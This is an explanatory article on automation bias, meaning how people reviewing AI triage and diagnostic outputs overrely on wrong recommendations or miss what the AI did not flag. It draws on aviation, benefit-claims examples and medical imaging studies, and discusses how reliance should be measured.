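# Automation bias in human review of AI triage and predictions

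## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s for people working with flight computers. It now also covers doctors who read scans that software has already marked and caseworkers who review claims that software has already scored. Organisations keep people in these roles to catch the software's mistakes, but people who see the software's answer first may stop working out their own.

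People also make the opposite mistake and reject automated outputs that are right. Any measure of automation bias has to include that error too, since a reviewer could avoid accepting bad outputs by rejecting every output.

### A review workflow from start to finish

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or risk to decide who looks at them, in what order and how closely. In an invented example, a city office that pays housing benefit receives claims online, each with payslips and a lease attached. An AI model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that it contains a mistake or a fraud. The software labels claims above a set threshold "query" and those below it "pay". Claims labelled "query" go to the top of a caseworker's queue, while the rest go into a longer queue and get a quicker look.

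The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who checks the AI output before or after it takes effect. The AI output is whatever the system shows the reviewer, in this case a label and a score. The caseworker accepts it with one click or overrides it by picking the other label and typing a reason. Then a payment or a letter asking for documents goes out, and the next claim comes up.

Offices want this arrangement because claims outnumber caseworkers and confirming a label takes less time than reaching a judgment from scratch. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) lists cost-cutting among the motives for adopting such systems, along with better and more objective decisions. In pathology, where specialists examine tissue under a microscope, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites staff shortages and rising workloads. It also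 explains that hospitals do not let the software decide alone because errors can harm patients and the law has not settled who is liable for a machine's mistake.

The reviewer is a safeguard, but the savings come from not having the reviewer redo the AI's work. A caseworker who reworked every claim from the original payslips would probably catch most of the AI's mistakes, but would save the office almost nothing.

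### Origins in aviation

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias while studying how people use automated aids in flight. By then, computers did much of the navigation, fuel calculation and fault detection, and they were usually right. In *Automation*, her final report on a NASA research agreement, Skitka describes the worry that aids built to remove human error would create new kinds of error. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when someone acts on a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

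People miss things with or without a computer, so Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared the two conditions in a simulated-flight experiment published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short trials on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for a total of 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

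The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these and caught 59%, while students without it missed 0.18 and caught 97%. The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's rate as 65%, which is inconsistent with the report's own average. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter of them followed the bad recommendation all six times, and only one student never did.

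*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) said the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. The full results are more mixed. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided students gave 83 correct responses and the unaided students 72. Across all 100 events, the aided group gave about 89 correct responses and the unaided group 84. The aid made people better overall but much worse when it failed. Whether it is worth using depends on how often it fails and how serious the consequences of a missed event are, and a simulator study of students in which the experimenters chose the failures can't establish either.

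On average, the aided students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it despite underestimating it, so blind trust does not explain the result very well. Omission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

In a follow-up, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students they must verify every recommendation and showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one also made no difference. Teaching students about the two errors by name lowered commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, but did not change omission errors.

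Researchers still disagree about how automation bias relates to complacency, an older idea from aviation. Complacency is a failure of monitoring, in which an operator with several tasks stops watching the one that usually runs without help. Automation bias occurs when an operator making a decision uses an automated aid's recommendation in place of the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that the two overlap a good deal because the same mechanisms of attention and decision-making produce both. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, found that researchers were still divided on how the concepts relate, and used the terms interchangeably.

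The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Taking other tasks away from a caseworker might correct poor monitoring, but it would help much less if the caseworker had read the payslip that contradicts the label and followed the label anyway.

### Four outcomes

An AI output is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or departs from it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows the AI output | Reviewer overrides it |
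| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI output is right** | Correct decision (appropriate reliance) | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **AI output is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision (appropriate reliance) |

Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

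Omission and commission errors both fall in the overreliance cell, but they differ in the kind of mistake the AI made first. If the model labels a valid claim "query" and the caseworker holds up the payment, that is a commission error. If the model labels a fraudulent claim "pay" and the caseworker lets it through, that is an omission error. The distinction was clearer in the simulator, where the automation gave no alert when it missed an event. Software that labels every case gives a reassuring label even to the cases it misses.

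All of these terms describe what people do, not how they feel. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but relies on the advice because it still seems the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general and still reject one piece of advice. A survey of whether caseworkers trust the software therefore cannot show which cell of the table their decisions fall into.

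The table also assumes that somebody can say whether an output was right. That is reasonable for a label on a benefit claim, but harder for large language models that answer in paragraphs, because an answer can be partly correct or concern a matter of taste. Some of their failures are still clear. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

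### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the benefit office handles 10,000 claims, the AI labels 500 of them wrongly, and a caseworker checks every one. Reviewer A catches 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. Reviewer B catches 30% and wrongly overrides 1%. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | AI alone | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI errors caught | 0 | 350 | 150 |
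| AI errors accepted | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 190 | 95 |
| **Errors left at the end** | **500** | **340** | **445** |

Both reviewers improve on the AI alone, but by less than their catch rates suggest. Reviewer A catches 350 mistakes and makes 190 new ones, for a net reduction of 160 errors. Reviewer B opens 10,000 files, for a net reduction of 55 errors.

Mistaken overrides of correct outputs add up because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. Reviewer A is 35 times as likely (70% against 2%), and Reviewer B is 30 times as likely.

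Suppose the office buys a better model that is wrong on only 100 claims in 10,000, and Reviewer A catches errors and overrides correct outputs at the same rates as before. Reviewer A catches 70 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrides 198 correct outputs, which leaves 228 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone. Reviewer A's checking reduced errors with the weaker model but now increases them.

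These totals count every error as equally bad, but a benefit office would not. A family that loses its rent money because of a wrong "query" is worse off than a city that overpays one claim by a few euros. An office that cared mostly about one kind of error could reasonably prefer a reviewer who made fewer of those errors but had a worse total.

### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

Many offices would not know any of the numbers in that table, because they would not know which 500 outputs were wrong. They can easily count how often reviewers accept the AI output, but in this example the best reviewer has the lowest agreement rate. Reviewer A agrees with the AI on 94.6% of claims, Reviewer B on about 97.6%, and a caseworker who clicks "accept" without reading on 100%.

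Rewarding low agreement would be just as much of a mistake. A hypothetical Reviewer C who overrides 540 claims at random, the same number as Reviewer A, would also have an agreement rate of 94.6%. Only about 27 of those overrides would correct AI errors, and the other 513 would replace correct decisions with wrong ones. Reviewer C would leave 986 errors, compared with 340 for Reviewer A, but the two would look identical on the office's dashboard.

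Schoeffer and colleagues work this out in general for decisions with two possible answers. In their example an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and the reviewer follows it on seven out of ten. If those are the same seven cases, the final accuracy is 100%. If all three overrides fall on correct outputs, it is 40%. A reviewer who follows 70% of the outputs with no ability to tell good from bad can expect 58%:

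expected accuracy = (share followed × AI accuracy) + (share overridden × AI error rate) = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Their analysis implies that reviewers who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones cannot expect to beat the AI alone, however often they follow it. A reviewer who does beat the AI must follow it more often than twice its accuracy minus 100%, which is 90% of the time for an AI that is right 95% of the time. With an AI this accurate, careful review and rubber-stamping both produce agreement rates above 90%, so the rate alone cannot distinguish them.

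*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, from the ability to tell cases apart. It compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, and splits their losses into a part from following the AI too much or too little and a part from failing to distinguish the cases. Reviewer C's problem is almost entirely a failure to distinguish the cases.

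Experimenters still report agreement with the AI fairly often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Eight reported the fraction of decisions that matched the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often people changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Neither measure takes into account whether the AI was right.

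### Measures that use the right answer

A better measure is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, which is 30% for Reviewer A and 70% for Reviewer B. Its counterpart is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, which is 2% for Reviewer A and 1% for Reviewer B. Among the 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found 13 that measured overreliance and eight that measured underreliance, so at least five measured overreliance but not underreliance.

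Measuring how often people accept wrong outputs also has a weakness, because it does not show what the AI changed. Reviewer B accepted 350 wrong labels, but perhaps 200 of those claims were so confusing that B would have got them wrong without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when a person and an AI give the same wrong answer, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the person or the person would have made the same mistake alone. The 1999 flight experiment addressed this problem with a control group that had no aid. The other solution is to have each person answer before seeing the AI output, then let them revise their answer.

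Rosbach and colleagues define automation bias as wrong advice overturning a correct first judgment, which can be counted when reviewers answer once before seeing the advice. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgment at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields. This strict count leaves out anyone who was wrong at first and stayed wrong because the AI agreed.

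Schemmer and colleagues propose a separate rate for each of the two errors. Both rates exclude cases where the first judgment and the AI agree.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

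A person who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and a person who never changes their answer scores the reverse. Someone who judged advice perfectly would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to do so in practice.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the group that saw the AI's answer with no explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. They read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, and the low RAIR as severe underreliance.

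The evidence supports the second reading better than the first. An RSR of 71.9% means that people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 28.1% of the time. They abandoned a wrong answer for a correct one 29.6% of the time. These similar rates are what one would expect if people switched in just over a quarter of disagreements, regardless of who was right. Their accuracy is consistent with this, at 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. A high RSR can simply reflect reluctance to switch, so the two rates need to be read together.

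Estimates on a scale need a different measure, because nobody simply accepts or rejects a number. The usual choice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. Like the switch fraction, it also doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

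In many real workflows, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, nobody makes an independent decision before the AI output appears, so measures that depend on a first judgment cannot be calculated. The benefit office could not calculate RAIR or RSR from its logs, even if it later learned the truth about every claim. The published figures come mostly from experiments. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the decision-makers were lay users or crowd workers, and about 45% of the studies set tasks that were not relevant to the participants' expertise.

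## Accepting a wrong AI recommendation

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before the evidence checks that answer instead of finding their own. The caseworker in the benefit office must decide whether "query" is the right label for a claim, and having already seen the label affects how they assess the claim.

### How a recommendation changes a judgment

Part of the effect is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that even an irrelevant number drew people's estimates toward it. An AI's estimate is relevant, so some movement toward it is sensible, but people also move toward it when it is worse than their own.

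Rosbach and colleagues measured this in their pathology experiment. They fitted an equation that predicts each expert's AI-assisted estimate of tumour cells from the expert's earlier, unaided estimate and the AI's own:

estimate with AI = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. When the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, its weight dropped to 0.30, compared with 0.64 for the expert's estimate. Taken at face value, these weights mean the experts discounted bad advice but still moved toward it.

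These weights may overstate the AI's influence. Two weeks passed between the estimates, and people who judge the same image twice often give different numbers. If a person's second estimate happens to be closer to the truth, and the AI's estimate is also close to the truth, the equation counts the change as the AI's influence. Nobody in the experiment made a second estimate without the AI, so there is no way to subtract this ordinary variation.

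A recommendation can also narrow the search for evidence. A radiologist who starts from a marked spot may look less carefully at the rest of the scan, and a doctor who starts from a suggested diagnosis may ask mostly about symptoms that fit it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow bad automated advice partly because they overlook signs of error and believe the system's judgment is better than their own. Most experiments record people's answers but not what they looked at, so there is less evidence for this effect than for anchoring.

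Accepting a recommendation also takes less effort than overriding it, because caseworkers have to type a reason only when they disagree. The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Disagreeing with the AI can also carry a legal risk. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read brain scans with and without AI software. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up on anything the software flagged, even when they doubted it, because of possible legal repercussions. Showing these doctors better evidence might not change what they do, because they would be following up on findings they already doubt.

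### How far accuracy falls

In the earlier benchmark, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image and believed it came from an AI system, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

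Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the experiment's error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that nobody's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment can show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

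The high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the effect, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in several hundred may be more likely to accept it than one who has already seen three that morning.

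Two years later, Qazi and colleagues published a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning.

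The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so if the score covers all six, the gap on those three would be about twice as large. Participants could also choose whether to consult the model, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

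Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so it is hard to tell how much harm the wrong advice did. The radiologists' 80% and the doctors' 84.9% already include any help from correct recommendations. Part of the drop is therefore the loss of that help, and the rest is harm from bad advice.

### Comparisons with no advice

Studies that include unaided judgments have mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology paper, cites a pooled estimate from earlier research in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%. In the mammography experiment, the share of wrong ratings among inexperienced readers rose from about 20% to about 80%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy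 significantly below its level without AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some, and the rest served as a control. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

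Much of the 55.8% seems to come from hard cases that mislead doctors and software in the same way, though without the hidden suggestions it might all have been attributed to automation bias. The remaining 17-point gap could be due to chance (P = 0.09), so the trial neither establishes overreliance nor rules out a large amount of it. Seeing the assistant's suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The assistant's maker is among the study's affiliations, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

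Another way to get a baseline is to have the same person judge the same case with and without the AI. Kim and colleagues did this with commercial software that looks for cerebral aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. The radiologists rated each artery segment from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

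In 19 of 30 readings without the software, the three least experienced readers, all in training, gave the falsely marked places a rating of 1. With the software, they did so in only 7 of 30. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these findings with the software, compared with 9 without it. Across all nine readers, most of the ratings that rose had started at 1, so the false alarms also influenced readers who had no doubts beforehand.

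The same trainees had found only 69% of the real aneurysms on their own, but found all of them with the software. A missed aneurysm is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, so in this set of 20 cases, finding more aneurysms seems to justify the extra scans. Ordinary practice is different because most patients are healthy. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 2% of patients have an aneurysm and the software catches 91.2% of those but wrongly flags 16.5% of everyone else. In 1,000 patients, that means about 18 correct flags and 162 false ones. Roughly one flag in ten would be real (the paper puts it at one in nine), so a trainee who ordered a scan for every flag would scan about nine healthy people for each patient with an aneurysm.

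### What the 7% in pathology means

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the amount a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times. They corrected a wrong judgment in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct one in the other 38. The researchers report those 38 cases, 7% of the 560 estimates, as automation bias.

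Switching to the AI's answer did slightly more harm than good when experts judged which side of the threshold a sample fell on. Yet the AI also made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. Overall accuracy can therefore improve without improving decisions that depend on a threshold.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. The 7% also isn't directly comparable to the mammography figures. As a share of all 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists' errors under wrong advice would be about 24%, and some of those readers would have made the same errors without the AI.

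The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Reversals were equally frequent with and without time pressure, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance. Across all estimates, the experts moved about 54% of the way toward the AI's estimate under time pressure and 48% without it, a statistically significant difference. This slightly greater reliance on the AI could plausibly have made their mistakes larger.

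### What expertise protects against

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong AI advice. In these studies, wrong advice often lowered performance, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

How much experience helps varies widely. The three most experienced readers in the aneurysm study gave the false alarms a rating of 1 as often with the software as without it, in 19 of 30 readings each. The most experienced mammogram readers averaged more than 15 years of practice and still got over half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Dratsch called this surprising in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society that published the experiment. The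 mammogram group had only five readers and the aneurysm group only three, so differences between individuals may explain some of the contrast.

The tasks also differ in how easily an expert can check the AI. The software's false alarms on brain scans were mostly vessel loops or funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, which a specialist can recognise by looking at the marked spot. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole assessment, and there may be no single spot an expert can check to decide whether it should be one step higher. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI helps doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but says no trial has tested it.

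Experts can also accept fewer wrong recommendations simply because they accept fewer recommendations overall. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10 years, for example). That calculation did not separate good advice from bad. Following the AI less often is an advantage only if the advice that experts reject is wrong.

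In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis 65.8% of the time, senior residents 84.0% and junior residents 79.7%. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases for professors, 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents.

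The professors had much better grounds for refusing than the junior residents did, but they were still wrong more often than right when they refused. The AI was very accurate. Across the study, participants using it corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an esophageal disease, however, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI had agreed with it.

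The effect of professional knowledge is also hard to separate from the effect of having a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The survey attributes the bias to many participants having no incentive to review the AI properly. That may be true of online workers, but the mammography experiment found a large effect even among experts doing a familiar task.

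Kahn and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with members of the public on a target-identification task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. They had military training and lessons on AI, but they had also chosen a career in which such mistakes can kill people, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors explain the difference.

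Knowing about AI is a separate matter from knowing the job. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the doctors in Pakistan from following wrong recommendations, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group. The training may have helped a lot and still left a gap of 14 points. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, adds warning cues for doctors with AI training.)

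### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that trials like the one by Qazi and colleagues show the effect of wrong information from any source. Doctors may also do worse after hearing a wrong opinion from a senior colleague or reading a mistake in a reference book. If the drop would be just as large, the 14 points measure how much doctors depend on outside information in general, rather than anything specific to automation.

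The trial's design leaves it open to this objection. The registration for *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) describes two groups, both of which received advice from a language model. The comparison shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, as most people would expect. The size of the effect is informative, but either explanation could account for it.

Separating them would take a group that receives the same wrong advice, word for word, but believes that it comes from a human colleague. It would also take a group with no advice at all. Suppose that unaided doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly, and that wrong advice under an AI label lowers this to 60%. If the same advice under a colleague's name also lowers it to 60%, the objection is right and the AI label adds nothing. If the colleague's version lowers it only to 70%, then 10 of the 15 points come from the belief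 that a machine gave the advice. (These figures are invented.)

The evidence tends to support the objection, since Sánchez describes an experiment in which identical wrong advice did similar harm whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the question as unsettled, because other research has found that people rely on machines more than on humans, or judge machines more harshly for the same mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues note that their experts moved about halfway toward the AI's advice, more than the 30% or so typical of advice in general. Those figures come from different tasks, so the difference may have nothing to do with the source of the advice.

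Showing people identical advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a colleague tests only the effect of what they believe about the source. Unlike a colleague, a language model can give a fluent, fully argued answer on every case, at any hour, and repeat the same mistake to thousands of doctors. Testing the effect of those differences would also require comparing real advice from both sources, matched for how often it is wrong.

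Even if doctors defer to wrong advice whether it comes from an AI or a person, the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI tool mainly needs to compare doctors who use it with unaided doctors, because the tool would add wrong advice that doctors would not otherwise have received. Comparing AI advice with human advice matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to both, reminding them that machines make mistakes will probably help less than changing when the advice appears or making it easier to check.

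## Missing what the AI did not flag

When the AI flags something by mistake, the reviewer knows where to look. A caseworker who gets a claim labelled "query" can compare the payslips with the form and see that they agree. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and recognise a normal vessel. When the AI flags nothing, the reviewer has to search the whole file or image to find out whether it missed something, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

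Reviewers are also less likely to discover these mistakes. A reviewer who dismisses a false flag learns that the software makes errors, but one who overlooks a cancer the software missed usually learns nothing. As Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the patient may walk out of the clinic. If the software started to miss more cancers, the change could go unnoticed for a long time. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, raised this worry about software updates in an editorial that Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

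Researchers who track radiologists' eyes sort misses into three kinds. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for longer and still reports nothing. According to Wolfe, each kind traditionally accounts for about a third of misses. An AI mark on the target should prevent most search errors because it draws the eyes there. Without a mark, all three errors remain possible, and a radiologist who has come to expect marks may search less thoroughly than they would without the software.

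### Mammograms the AI got wrong

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this on ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eye movements. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with commercial AI software that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy cases it had flagged.

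Readers caught a median of 71% of the 14 cancers the AI missed (about ten) when they worked without it, but only 39% (five or six) when they worked with it. Because they caught most of these cancers without the AI, the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the misses.

The false flags had the opposite effect from the software alarms in the aneurysm study, which led trainees to order more scans. Median specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Hall takes this as evidence that radiologists handle false flags well, but readers still recalled more than half of the 14 healthy women, down from about 11 without the AI.

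Readers were therefore less willing to call a case suspicious in the second round, whether the AI had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm. The software may have caused both changes. A low score beside a mark could reassure a reader, and so could the absence of marks on other areas that had looked doubtful. On one healthy mammogram described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI showed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on that image without the AI, but only two did so with it.

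The order of the rounds could also explain this pattern, because everyone read without AI first. Readers who became more cautious about recalling women between the rounds, for any reason, would have produced the same result. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have controlled for this. The eye-tracking results count somewhat against this explanation, though, because eye movements changed only in cases where the AI was wrong, and a general change between rounds should have affected the other cases too.

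When the AI missed a cancer, readers made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without AI. On the AI's false flags, fixations became shorter, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, according to the abstract by Taib and colleagues. AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers instead, but a passage from the full paper that Hall quotes supports the abstract, describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts.

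Both differences are small. Over a 25-second reading, the lower rate means a difference of less than one fixation, which hardly seems enough to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found on their own. The average rate also does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. They may have skipped it, or looked at it and decided that an unmarked spot was probably harmless.

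The mix of cases was very unlike that of a screening clinic. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. The readers had little experience with such software, and the study used only one product. The 32-point drop shows that the absence of a mark can strongly influence experienced readers, but neither this study nor the earlier mammography experiment shows how often that happens in practice.

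The researchers advise software makers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false flags. They also warn against adding marks, because reading took longer when there were more of them. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The software already marked anything that scored at least 10 out of 100. A lower threshold would catch some more cancers but also add marks, so reducing misses without adding marks would take a more accurate model.

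### When a narrower search helps

In an eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI. AI raised the main measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), by 4%. The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

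In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), radiologists looked at the cancers for longer with AI (5.4 seconds compared with 4.4). Their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% compared with 11.1%), and total reading time hardly changed. The researchers call this a more efficient search, and it was for these cases. Sensitivity and specificity also rose slightly, but these changes could be due to chance.

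The two studies are compatible. Spending less time on unmarked tissue helps a radiologist find cancers the AI has marked but makes it easier to miss the others. Gommers and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually helpful, whereas Taib and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI failed. The students in the 1999 flight simulator study likewise did better overall with the aid but missed far more when it gave no alert.

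Narrowing the search does not always pay off overall. In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they used an artificial system designed to perform like good commercial software. The users spent more time on marked areas and searched the rest less completely. Drew told AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that the gain on marked targets was "roughly balanced" by the loss on unmarked ones. (CAD, or computer-aided detection, is the older name for software that marks suspicious spots.)

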